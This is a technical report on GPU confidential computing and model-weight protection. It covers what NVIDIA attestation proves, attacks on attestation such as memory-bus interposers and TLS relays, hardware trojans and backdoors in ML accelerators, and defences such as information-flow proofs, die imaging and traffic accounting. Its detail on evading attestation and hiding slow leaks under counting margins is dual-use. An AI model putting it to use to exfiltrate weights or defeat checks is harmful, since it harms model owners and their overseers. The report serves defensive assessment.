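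2. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether each certificate is still valid. A pass shows that NVIDIA has not withdrawn its approval of the chip or of any authority above it.
3. It sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce, and gets back a signed report that includes it. The report has 64 records, each with a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. If the signature and the nonce are correct, the certified GPU produced this report in answer to this request, and nobody altered it on the way.
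4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for the driver and for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on the files and compares the measurements with the values they allow. A match shows that the GPU's measured firmware and settings are ones NVIDIA has published as good.

The revocation check is the part of this procedure most likely to help against a trojan, but only after somebody has found one. NVIDIA could then revoke the certificates of the affected chips, and verifiers would start rejecting them. A customer who attests a GPU once and then runs it for months would miss the revocation. NVIDIA can also revoke reference files, which means that the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

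The reference file for the driver has a misleading name. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. According to a reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. The customer has to check the driver through the CVM's own attestation. The driver holds the session keys, so a malicious driver could leak data without any trojan. The user also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't include a way to do it.

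The 64 records also leave out much of the GPU's state. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose to measure registers that matter for security, along with evidence that confidential mode had finished setting up. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that the current verification tools can return for each GPU. They cover certificates, signatures, nonces, version numbers, secure boot, debugging and the comparison of measurements, but not the layout or behaviour of circuits.

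Another company's service doesn't check anything more about the GPU. Intel says its Trust Authority verifies the processor's evidence but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's result in its own. NVIDIA's open-source verifier can run inside the CVM, where the customer can inspect it, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

Passing attestation confirms that a chip came from NVIDIA and runs NVIDIA's firmware. It does not show whether NVIDIA and its suppliers built the circuits as NVIDIA intended, and checking that requires examining the design or the chip itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that customers need attestation to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing", which overstates what it can do because the vendor supplies the key, the certificates and the reference values.

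### Which kinds of tampering the checks catch

People often discuss altered firmware, counterfeit devices and altered chips together as "compromised hardware", but attestation handles them very differently.

| What the attacker did | Check that should catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Altered the GPU's firmware | Secure boot and the comparison with reference values | A flaw in the boot code, or stolen signing keys |
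| Installed a counterfeit GPU | The certificate chain | A key extracted from a genuine chip |
| Swapped in a different genuine GPU | The device's identifier, compared with the customer's own list | The customer keeps no list |
| Altered the circuits of a genuine chip before NVIDIA certified it | None | It passes as it is |

The two defences against altered firmware back each other up. An attacker who stole the firmware signing key could get past secure boot, but the altered firmware's measurements would not match the published values. To pass both checks, the attacker would also need NVIDIA's signature on a false reference file.

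A valid certificate chain alone cannot show that a GPU is the one the customer inspected or approved, because any genuine, unrevoked GPU of the right kind has one. The verification results include a unique identifier for each device, so a customer who records these identifiers when the machines are installed can notice if a GPU is swapped later.

An altered genuine chip would probably pass every step. This is an inference from the published procedure, and Gu and colleagues did not test it. The sequence would run as follows:

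1. The attacker changes the circuits in the design files or at the factory.
2. The factory makes the chip, and its production tests miss the change.
3. The chip receives its identity key, and NVIDIA certifies it along with all the others.
4. The chip boots NVIDIA's own signed firmware, because the attacker has left the firmware alone.
5. The chip measures that firmware and its settings, finds values that match NVIDIA's, and signs the report with its genuine key.

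The trojan wouldn't have to forge anything, because every measurement in the attestation report would be true. This inference depends on step 2, since a factory that noticed the change would discard the chip. It also assumes that NVIDIA doesn't examine each chip's circuits before certifying it, and the published accounts don't describe any such examination.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a root of trust rests on immutability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification). Both are valuable against attacks after manufacture. But if an attacker has already changed the circuits by then, immutability preserves the change, and a proof about the design applies only to chips that match it.

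Attestation narrows the attacker's options somewhat. A trojan that needs altered firmware should fail the checks, so the attacker has to build the whole trojan into the circuits. But attestation wouldn't detect a trojan built this way, and attesting the GPU doesn't affect what the host can export. Passing attestation therefore rules out none of the attack's four conditions.

### What outsiders can learn by querying the chip

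A suspicious customer might try to find hidden functions by reading the GPU's registers. The H100 register scan by Gu and colleagues shows how far that gets. They ran it with confidential mode off as well as on, making 4,194,304 reads each time:

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94%, or about 333,000 reads | 0.02%, or 1,042 reads |
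| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides nearly all the values the host could otherwise read, which is good evidence that this part of confidential mode worked on the tested GPU. The 1,042 fields still readable may all be for managing the GPU, but outsiders cannot confirm this without NVIDIA's register specifications, and NVIDIA's open-source driver and tools refer to only a limited number of fields. The value in a register doesn't show which circuit wrote it or what else that circuit does. Watching a value change while the GPU works might suggest that it is a temperature or a counter, but the same field could have a second use.

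The zeros are also ambiguous, because a zero may mean either that no register exists at that address or that the firewall is hiding one. A trojan might not use a register. Comparing scans from several GPUs would also not expose a change that every chip of that model shares.

Outsiders don't know for certain which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. NVIDIA named one security processor in a conference talk and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because both processors are inside the trust boundary. That is reasonable for the attackers they considered, but someone looking for a trojan would want to know which circuits the report depends on.

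### Attacks on attestation itself

So far, we have assumed that a successful attestation means the report is genuine and describes the machine the customer is using. Two lines of recent research show how an attacker can break that assumption without a trojan, so an assessor should address these attacks before worrying about altered chips.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company made public an attack on the attestation of server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they attached a recording device, called an interposer, to the connection between a processor and its DDR5 memory. They built the set-up from secondhand equipment for under $1,000. The memory encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce repeated ciphertext. The researchers used this weakness to recover an attestation key from an Intel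 machine whose security status was fully up to date, and they could then sign false reports for CVMs that had no protection. The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system.

The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU's keys, while the workload ran unprotected. They demonstrated this on a chatbot interface and a tool for hosting programming notebooks, both built on dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in CVMs. The GPU's report proves that a certified GPU answered a request, but the customer relies on attested software in the CVM to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. If the processor's report is forged, the customer no longer knows what software is running.

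Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel believes a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, cannot fix the encryption in current chips. NVIDIA's goals are wider, as Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers on DDR memory among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should withstand. But the GPU depends on processors whose makers exclude these attacks, so a buyer has to rely on the physical security of the data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the machine's location or accepting only processors known to be in secure places.

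The other line of research concerns the connection between the customer and the CVM. The connection usually runs over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Attested TLS adds the CVM's attestation evidence to the connection so the customer can tell where the encryption ends. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

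An attacker can exploit such a mismatch by diverting the connection. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs that send attestation evidence in place of the usual server certificate. In both, the client learns what kind of machine it has reached, but not whether it is the machine it wanted. According to the IETF working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. TEE.fail shows how an attacker might obtain such a key.

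In a relay attack, the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while it is connected to another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied designs that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. They used ProVerif, a tool for formally analysing protocols, to model seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and found all seven insecure. They recommend attesting after the handshake and argue that the evidence must depend on a secret the two ends share. Their draft is a work in progress, but a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the underlying paper.

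To use a relay, an attacker needs the temporary private key that the CVM uses for its TLS connection. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary of the vulnerability in the confidential computing platform Cocos AI, says getting the key takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues write that these designs fail "even without physical access", and Sardar (2026) adds that the key could leak through faulty code or be available to whoever supplies it to the CVM. An assessor should therefore ask where the key comes from and who could copy it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) entry lists no known exploitation.

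Vendors have taken the relay findings more seriously than Intel and AMD took TEE.fail, probably because they can fix the problem in software. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 and two with higher severity scores in August. Edgeless Systems published advisories in July and August. In September, Privasys, another affected vendor, moved two of its implementations to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the products of Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable that month.

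*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which an organisation endorses the machines it owns so that a client could refuse to connect to a machine outside a trusted organisation's control. It treats binding the server's certificate into the evidence as a strong defence against relays. Sardar and colleagues found that binding the server's public key fails if the attacker has the private key, so the defence works only if the organisation keeps attackers away from its machines and keys.

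All these remedies help a customer establish which machine produced a report. An altered GPU inside the right machine would still pass.

### Wording an assessor can defend

After a successful attestation, an assessor can describe the GPU's identity, firmware and settings with some confidence. Phrases such as "verified hardware" or "unmodified GPU" overstate the result, because readers will take them to include the circuits. The assessor should call the GPU "the approved device" only if somebody compared its identifier with a list of approved devices, and should mention the driver only if the CVM's attestation covered it.

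If the assessor has made those comparisons, checked how the connection binds to the CVM and reviewed the site's physical security, the following statement would be defensible:

> On the date of the test, a GPU signed a fresh attestation report with a key that NVIDIA had certified and not revoked. The GPU's identifier matched the customer's inventory, and its measured firmware and settings matched NVIDIA's reference values. Secure boot was on, and debugging was off. A separate attestation covered the CVM and the NVIDIA driver inside it, over a connection bound to that CVM. These findings hold only if no attacker has obtained the processor's attestation keys or the CVM's connection keys. They do not establish that the GPU's circuits match NVIDIA's design, or that the GPU encrypts everything it writes where the host can read it.

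## Judging the chip's design and manufacture

Attestation measures firmware and settings, so an assessor who worries about altered circuits has to examine the chip's design, its manufacture or the finished silicon. How much effort that deserves depends partly on how plausible the trojan is. Researchers have put small trojans into AI accelerators, and one team has used a trojan to leak a model's weights. Getting access to a commercial GPU's design or production line is harder. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) suggests that nation-states and multinational corporations could carry out this kind of attack, and adds that a single rogue participant in the supply chain is often enough. Most other attackers would find it far easier to steal credentials or attack the CVM.

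### Where a trojan could enter the chip

Engineers first describe a chip in code, as a register-transfer level (RTL) design that specifies how data moves between the chip's registers each clock cycle. Software tools convert the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, which gives the shape and position of everything on the silicon. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuits onto wafers. An attacker could insert a trojan at any of these steps, and the people with a chance to catch it would differ from step to step.

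| Stage | Who could insert a trojan | Who could inspect | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | The block's supplier, or someone who intercepts the files | The GPU vendor, if it receives readable code | Functions inside encrypted or poorly documented blocks |
| The vendor's own design | An engineer, or an intruder with access to the design files | The vendor's reviewers, and auditors it invites | A change that looks like an ordinary feature |
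| Design tools | The toolmaker, or someone who tampers with the vendor's copy | The vendor, by checking the output with unrelated tools | A change that the second tool also misses |
| Hand-off and foundry | Anyone who can alter the layout files or the masks | The vendor, or a laboratory that holds the layout, by imaging chips | Altered gates that look like the originals |

A vendor that buys a block may not be able to read its code. Warnecke and colleagues attacked an accelerator that Xilinx distributes as code encrypted under IEEE 1735, an industry standard. They note that published attacks on the standard make it feasible to recover the code, change it and encrypt it again. The encryption therefore hinders an honest reviewer but does not guarantee that the block arrived unaltered.

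The vendor's own engineers are best placed to notice a circuit that has no purpose, because they know what each circuit is for. But a check is worth little if the person who planted the trojan also runs the check, which is why Warnecke and colleagues dismiss formal verification when the designer is the attacker. A large vendor can reduce this risk by having one team write each block and another approve it. Cloud customers cannot inspect anything at this stage unless the vendor lets them.

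An attack at the foundry doesn't need the whole foundry's cooperation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) describe how one employee with access to the chip's design files, or an outsider who intercepts them, could swap a few gates, and the foundry would then make the altered chip through its normal process. They don't consider a foundry that is malicious throughout, because they see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control.

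An insider at the vendor would know which circuits carry plaintext from the CPR. An attacker at the foundry receives only the shapes in the chip's layout and would have to work out what they do, which is very difficult on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. However, the foundry attacker has the advantage of acting after the vendor has finished all its design reviews.

### Trojans that researchers have built

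Three published trojans come closest to the attack considered here. Two of them change a model's answers, and the third leaks its weights.

Warnecke and colleagues built their trojan on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The trojan stayed dormant until they loaded a short list of replacement weights, which it swapped in as the model streamed into the accelerator. A traffic-sign model then classified stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever the image contained a certain patch. The copy of the model outside the chip never changed, so a cryptographic check of the weights would have passed. The trojan also didn't slow the accelerator.

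*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. The attack altered at most three of the model's neurons to produce unusually high values when an image contained a trigger. A circuit in the accelerator detected those values and forced a wrong answer. On a clean chip, the altered model classified images with the trigger correctly, and software that scans models for backdoors found nothing. The attacker has to alter the model as well as the chip, and a GPU maker could not alter weights that arrive encrypted from the customer's CVM.

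*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan with the same aim as the GPU attack. It hid one byte of a model's weights in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi frame, and a second radio nearby collected the bytes. At about 3,105 bytes a second, leaking a 22-megabyte image model takes just under two hours. The researchers' FPGA had no room for the accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The prototype therefore tested the radio channel but not the connection from the accelerator's memory to the transmitter. The researchers argue that this connection would be feasible if the accelerator and transmitter were on one chip.

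| Study | Platform | Added hardware | Result | Difference from copying tensors by DMA on a data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA | 0.24% more circuit area | Trigger worked in 78% of cases | Changes weights inside the chip and sends nothing out |
| Barbaza and colleagues | Wi-Fi transmitter on an FPGA | About 1% more logic | Leaked models of up to 22 megabytes | Uses radio, with no CPR or encryption unit to get past |
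| Amgain and colleagues | Circuit estimates for a 45-nanometre process, with no chip made | At most 0.1% more area and 3.4% more power | Trigger worked in 93% to 100% of cases | Changes answers, needs an altered model, and excludes commercial GPUs |

The percentages in the table would be far smaller for the same circuit on a data-centre GPU. Amgain and colleagues explain that their trojan has a fixed size, so its share of the area and power depends on the accelerator around it. A search for extra area or power would be even less likely to find it on a GPU.

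At the radio study's rate, leaking the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would take about 298 days. Even in its early release, the H100's confidential mode could transfer the same amount in about twenty seconds, so a trojan that could use the GPU's link to the host would have ample capacity to leak a large model. But nobody has publicly shown a trojan getting past the confinement and encryption that a confidential GPU puts in front of that link.

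Monitoring the model is a weak defence against a trojan that only copies data, because every activation and answer stays correct. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia recommends checking the fabricated silicon and tracking the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Tracking may well expose a trojan that changes answers, but only the silicon check also applies to one that just copies data.

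A search of arXiv preprints on 4 December 2026 found no hardware trojan in a GPU that copies data out by DMA. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so a case may have been published elsewhere. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists several GPU "trojans" that pass data to a spy at up to 24 megabytes a second, but these are programs, not hardware. They share the GPU with the spy and signal by slowing it down. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that trojans implanted in GPUs could extract information, but they cite a 2021 survey for this and give no demonstration.

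The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such trojan exists. Academic researchers cannot modify NVIDIA's designs, and Warnecke and colleagues chose an FPGA partly because they could get access to one. A state that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. An assessor can fairly call the attack plausible for a well-resourced attacker but undemonstrated on NVIDIA's GPUs.

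### Proving where plaintext can go

Before manufacture, a vendor can search the design for paths that secret data shouldn't take, without knowing what a trojan would look like. Information-flow verification does this by labelling some data as secret and tracking the label through the RTL. Barbaza and colleagues say the technique could expose the connection between the weight memory and the radio in their own trojan, but only to someone who has the RTL. NVIDIA could therefore use it on its own GPUs, but its customers couldn't, because they don't have the RTL.

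For a confidential GPU, the property to prove is:

> No data flows from the CPR to an external interface except through the encryption unit.

"External interface" has to cover every exit the host can read, because a proof limited to the PCIe port would leave the rest open.

The tool makes the property exact by comparing two runs of the same design. The runs have the same starting state and inputs, except for the values in the CPR. The property fails if any external interface shows a difference that did not come through the encryption unit. Without the exception for encryption, this requirement is what computer scientists call noninterference.

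Suppose that an eight-bit signal *w* leaves the CPR with the label "secret", and that two paths lead from it to the PCIe port. One path goes through the encryption unit, *E*. The other goes through a buffer that the GPU uses for its internal copies. A control signal *c* selects the path:

port = *E*(*w*) when *c* = 0

port = *w* when *c* = 1

The tool tries two values of *w*, here 5 and 9, with invented ciphertexts:

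| *c* | Port when *w* = 5 | Port when *w* = 9 | Label at the port | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203 | 48 | Cleared by the encryption unit | Allowed |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Secret | Property fails |

The value at the port differs between the two runs even when *c* is 0, because different plaintexts give different ciphertexts. The property therefore needs an exception, so the tool clears the label at the encryption unit. When *c* is 1, the label reaches the port.

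The second path is harmless if *c* can never be 1 while *w* holds data from the CPR. A formal tool tries to prove this for every state the design can reach. If the proof fails, the tool can usually produce an input sequence that opens the path, and an engineer can then find out whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. Simulation covers only the sequences that somebody runs. If only one state in 2⁶⁴ set *c* to 1, a simulator checking a billion states a second would need about 585 years to check them all.

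A complete proof for the vendor's finished design would rule out the second of the attack's four conditions, a write path that skips encryption, in the design itself. Several things can weaken the proof.

One thing to check is the list of exceptions to the property. Even an H100 without a trojan sends semaphores in plaintext, and when a semaphore changes may depend on the data the GPU is processing. A strict version of the property would fail on such a GPU, so the vendor has to permit some flows. Each permitted flow could also carry stolen data. For example, if a proof allows a 32-bit field to take any value, each write could contain 32 bits of a model's weights. A reviewer should therefore ask which values each exception allows and how often the GPU may send them.

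The proof also assumes that the encryption unit works correctly. The tool would clear the label even if the unit used a key that the attacker knew, or passed the data through unchanged. The vendor needs separate proofs that the unit computes AES-GCM correctly with the session key, that it never reuses an initialization vector with the same key, and that the key cannot reach an external interface. The vendor also needs to show that the circuits that mark memory as protected cannot leave any protected memory unmarked, because the tool does not track data that never received the label.

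GPUs are also difficult to verify because of their size. Engineers generally have to verify such large chips block by block, making assumptions at each border about how the neighbouring blocks behave. If an assumption is wrong, they can miss a forbidden flow of information. Warnecke and colleagues add that using information-flow tools requires at least some knowledge of a block's internals to choose where to look, which is a problem for encrypted blocks from other companies.

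The vendor could start with the firewall, copy engines and link interfaces around the CPR. If it can prove that the compute engines cannot write outside the CPR, it doesn't need to trace every calculation inside them. NVIDIA's published descriptions of the confidential mode don't include such a proof, though the company may have done this work privately.

### Why the proof does not cover the foundry

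The vendor can extend a proof about the RTL part of the way to the finished chip. Equivalence checkers compare the netlist with the RTL and report differences in logic, and another standard check compares the layout with the netlist. Checks on the vendor's files cannot reveal a change made to the foundry's copy of the layout.

Dorschel and colleagues show how small that change can be. They produced complete layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core, for two manufacturing processes. They then replaced two gates in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version with gates that give the opposite output, leaving the rest of the wiring the same. The altered core treats every program as though it had the highest privileges. Any proof about Ibex's RTL would remain valid, even though the chip would violate what was proved.

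The researchers did not manufacture these chips, and they acknowledge that the change would be noticed once a program tried a forbidden operation. A stealthier version would need many more altered gates, and so might a trojan that exports tensors from a GPU. But the H100 also relies on circuits that either allow or block data leaving protected memory, so an assessor should not assume that a dangerous change must be large.

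### Testing finished chips

Functional testing means running programs on a finished chip and checking whether the chip behaves correctly. A trojan's designer can defeat routine tests by making the trojan act only in rare circumstances, so researchers look for tests that deliberately create rare circumstances.

Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, tried this on processors whose designs the tester cannot see. They identified rare events inside an open-source processor core and had a language model write programs to trigger them. They then ran the programs on two other small cores, treating their designs as hidden. On both, the programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events.

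That result is encouraging for small processors, but it measures how often trojans were activated, not how often they were detected. A tester still has to notice what an activated trojan does. If it copies tensors to shared memory, the GPU's calculations are still correct, so the test passes unless someone also checks what the GPU wrote and where. The method also needs an open design that resembles the chip under test, and NVIDIA has published none for its data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA could write better tests than any outsider because it has the real design.

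Testers can also compare a suspect chip with a reference chip known to be clean, looking for differences in power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing or temperature. Amgain and colleagues expect normal variation between chips to hide their trojan, and Barbaza and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in power use from theirs.

With a GPU, the harder problem is finding a trojan-free reference. A trojan in the H100's design would be in every H100, so none could be used as the reference. A laboratory could measure several GPUs, then take them apart and image them. If the images showed no trojan, the earlier measurements could serve as a reference for the rest of the batch, but that reference would be only as reliable as the imaging. Comparison is more useful against an attacker who altered only some chips, since those might measure differently from the others.

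### Imaging sampled dies

Imaging is the most direct way to check that a foundry made what the vendor ordered. A laboratory opens the package, grinds or etches the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the vendor's layout.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for trojans, and another team tried to find them. Every change the second team missed was on the 28-nanometre chip. One of the researchers suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably improve the detection software enough to catch those too.

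Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to see whether better software would be enough. These chips consist largely of standard cells, which are ready-made gates from a library. The researchers compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, in cells of equal width but different function. A score of 1 means that two cells' via patterns match.

| Feature size | Average similarity | Pairs scoring 1 | Swaps missed among the ten most similar pairs |
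|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | Almost none, apart from the pair scoring 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | About 20% or fewer for eight pairs, about half for the other two |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | The pair scoring 1, and some swaps in other pairs |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Most swaps in the five pairs scoring 1, far fewer in the rest |

The new method found every change in the original contest, but those changes were more or less arbitrary swaps. An attacker who knew the cell library would choose two cells that look the same. Many of the most similar pairs consist of a gate and its opposite, the kind of swap the researchers used in Ibex. Better software cannot do much to tell these pairs apart in the same images. Microscopy that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might separate some of them, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult over a whole die.

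Neither study covers the processes used to make current AI chips. TSMC makes the H100 on a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres. The results suggest that smaller features make inspection harder, but the trend is uneven, since the 40-nanometre library had the fewest highly similar cells. Determining how hard a particular GPU would be to inspect requires examining its own cell library.

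A GPU's large size makes it slow to image. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. At ten nanometres per pixel, which may be too coarse for such a fine manufacturing process, an image of one layer would contain about eight trillion pixels. A microscope recording ten million pixels a second would need more than nine days for that layer, not counting repeats or sample preparation.

Inspection is harder still when a package contains several dies. Blackwell joins two large dies and surrounds them with stacks of memory. The laboratory has to separate these parts without damaging the layers it needs to inspect, then compare each part with the layout for that part, which may belong to another company. It also has to check the connections between dies. It should inspect the GPU dies first, because a trojan in a memory stack might have access to plaintext but would still need the GPU to carry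 it to the host.

Imaging destroys the chip, so a customer can never image the GPU that will run its model. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues write that they either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or lack the resolution. Laboratories therefore have to draw conclusions from samples. If a fraction *f* of the chips carry the trojan and the laboratory images *n* of them, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is:

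1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the attacker changed the masks for the whole production run, *f* is 1 and examining a single die is enough. If only 1% of chips are altered, examining ten dies gives about a 10% chance of finding an altered one, and a 95% chance requires 299 dies. Altering a small share of chips would probably require a second set of masks and careful handling at the foundry, which makes it harder to do and to hide from the staff. The formula also assumes that the laboratory can recognise the trojan.

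Imaging cannot catch a trojan that was already in the layout, because the chip would match the layout it is compared against. It can only reveal changes made after the design was handed off for manufacture. Information-flow verification covers the design before that point, so a vendor that uses only one of the two methods leaves the other stage unchecked.

### What a large buyer can ask of a vendor

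A government or an AI company that orders GPUs by the thousand can make evidence about their design and manufacture a condition of the contract, but a customer who rents a few has little leverage to demand it.

| Evidence | What the buyer should look for | When the vendor has to begin |
|---|---|---|
| List of purchased blocks that handle plaintext or external links | Each supplier, readable code and a record of changes | Before choosing the blocks |
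| Records of access to design files | Staff vetting, separate approval of changes, and logs | At the start of the design |
| Checks on design tools | Comparison of the netlist with the RTL by an unrelated tool | Before producing the netlist |
| Information-flow report | The exact property, every exception and assumption, and the design version it covers | While the RTL can still change |
| Review of the cell library | Look-alike cells identified, and avoided around the CPR's boundary | Before layout |
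| Custody of layout and masks | Cryptographic fingerprints of the files, compared at each hand-off | Before sending the files |
| Imaging report | Number of dies, layers and area covered, and the miss rate on planted changes | When the first chips arrive, under a plan agreed earlier |
| Production records | A link from each GPU's identifier to its batch and masks | Before production |

If a laboratory's imaging report lists no changes, the buyer can't easily interpret it without knowing which changes the laboratory would miss. The vendor can test this by giving the laboratory some altered layouts to compare with genuine chips, including ones with look-alike cells swapped, without saying where the changes are. The cell library review is probably the best value on the list. Dorschel and colleagues say that designers can identify indistinguishable cells in advance and avoid them with little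 effect on area or speed.

Vendors will be reluctant to hand over RTL and layouts, which are among their most valuable secrets. An independent auditor could examine them on the vendor's premises, rerun the proofs and give the buyer a signed report. Warnecke and colleagues describe the alternative of publishing the whole design so that anyone could verify it, though they note that a foundry could still swap in an altered version. NVIDIA seems unlikely to publish its GPU designs, so an audit is the more realistic request.

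A new GPU takes years to get from early design to delivery. A buyer who asks for an information-flow proof after the masks exist may still get one, but if the proof fails, the vendor has to revise the chip. Replacing look-alike cells also requires new masks. A buyer preparing for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, with GPUs due around 2030 should therefore be negotiating in 2026 or 2027.

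For GPUs already on the market, a buyer can still ask the vendor to run information-flow checks on the archived RTL and to have dies imaged, but the vendor cannot retroactively create the access logs and custody records it failed to keep.

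## Accounting for the data the GPU sends to the host

A customer who cannot get the chip's design checked can still watch how much data the GPU sends while it works. A trojan that copies tensors to the host creates traffic that the customer's workload doesn't need. Somebody could count the bytes leaving the GPU and subtract those the workload should have sent:

excess = bytes counted − bytes the workload explains

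This comparison needs no knowledge of the trojan's circuits, and it works even if the trojan disguises the data. It removes none of the attack's four conditions, but it could reveal a leak early enough for the operator to disconnect the server. It is useful only if the attacker cannot falsify the count and the workload sends little data of its own.

### How quickly 80 gigabytes could leave

The H100 connects to its server through a PCIe 5.0 link with sixteen lanes. Each lane makes 32 billion one-bit transfers a second, and the link's encoding uses 2 of every 130 bits, which leaves about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction. At that rate, a trojan could send the contents of an 80-gigabyte GPU almost at once:

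| Rate of the leak | Share of the link | Time to send 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 63 GB/s | 100% | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.63 GB/s | 1% | 127 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 0.0016% | 22 hours |

Model weights often stay on a GPU for weeks, so an attacker can leak them slowly. Almost any counter would reveal a link running at full speed, but a defender needs to know whether the count would also reveal a leak of one megabyte a second or less.

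### What the workload explains

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses the scores to choose the next token. Suppose a GPU processes 256 sequences at once at 50 steps a second, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

If the GPU chooses the tokens itself, it has to return only a four-byte number for each one:

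256 × 50 × 4 bytes = 51,200 bytes a second, or about 51 kB/s

If software in the CVM chooses them, the GPU may have to return all the scores, at two bytes each:

256 × 50 × 128,000 × 2 bytes = about 3.3 GB/s

The users see the same text in both cases, but the second design sends 64,000 times as much data. A leak of 1 MB/s would add 86 gigabytes a day. That would stand out clearly in the first design, which is expected to send 4.4 gigabytes a day, but it would increase the second design's traffic by only 0.03%.

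Real systems can come close to the smaller figure. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe a server that handled 128 requests at once and returned about 512 bytes of chosen tokens per step, or about four bytes per request. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that almost nothing crosses PCIe at each step while the weights and cache stay on the GPU.

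The cache holds intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. When GPU memory runs short, the serving software can offload part of the cache to the CVM's memory. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the default policy moved 2.3 GiB (about 2.5 gigabytes) off the GPU. When they set the software to offload only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the volume fell to 2.3 megabytes. The change also cut the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds, so an operator might want it for speed alone.

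Training jobs send out checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and its training state. Checkpoints are large, but their size can be predicted from the number of values saved. They also come in bursts, so the defender can count the traffic between bursts separately and expect very little. A trojan could still hold its data until a burst and send it then.

### The smallest excess a count can reveal

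Even an accurate count won't exactly match the expected total, because the link also carries packet headers, authentication tags and status messages. For example, Asad and Grunseid recorded the calls to a CVM's decryption software while the CVM received 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU, and the calls added up to 8.44 GiB. They were checking which software did the decryption, and they don't explain the 2.3% difference.

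If a defender had to tolerate a 2.3% difference, a trojan could hide a leak of that size. The table shows how long the trojan would take to send 80 gigabytes. The offloading interval and checkpoint size are invented for the example.

| What the GPU normally sends | Explained rate | Leak hidden by a 2.3% margin | Time to leak 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers only | 51 kB/s | 1.2 kB/s | About 2 years |
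| The 20 best scores for each token, with their token numbers | 1.5 MB/s | 35 kB/s | 26 days |
| A 40 GB checkpoint every hour | 11 MB/s | 256 kB/s | 3.6 days |
| 2.3 GiB of offloaded cache every minute | 41 MB/s | 0.95 MB/s | 23 hours |
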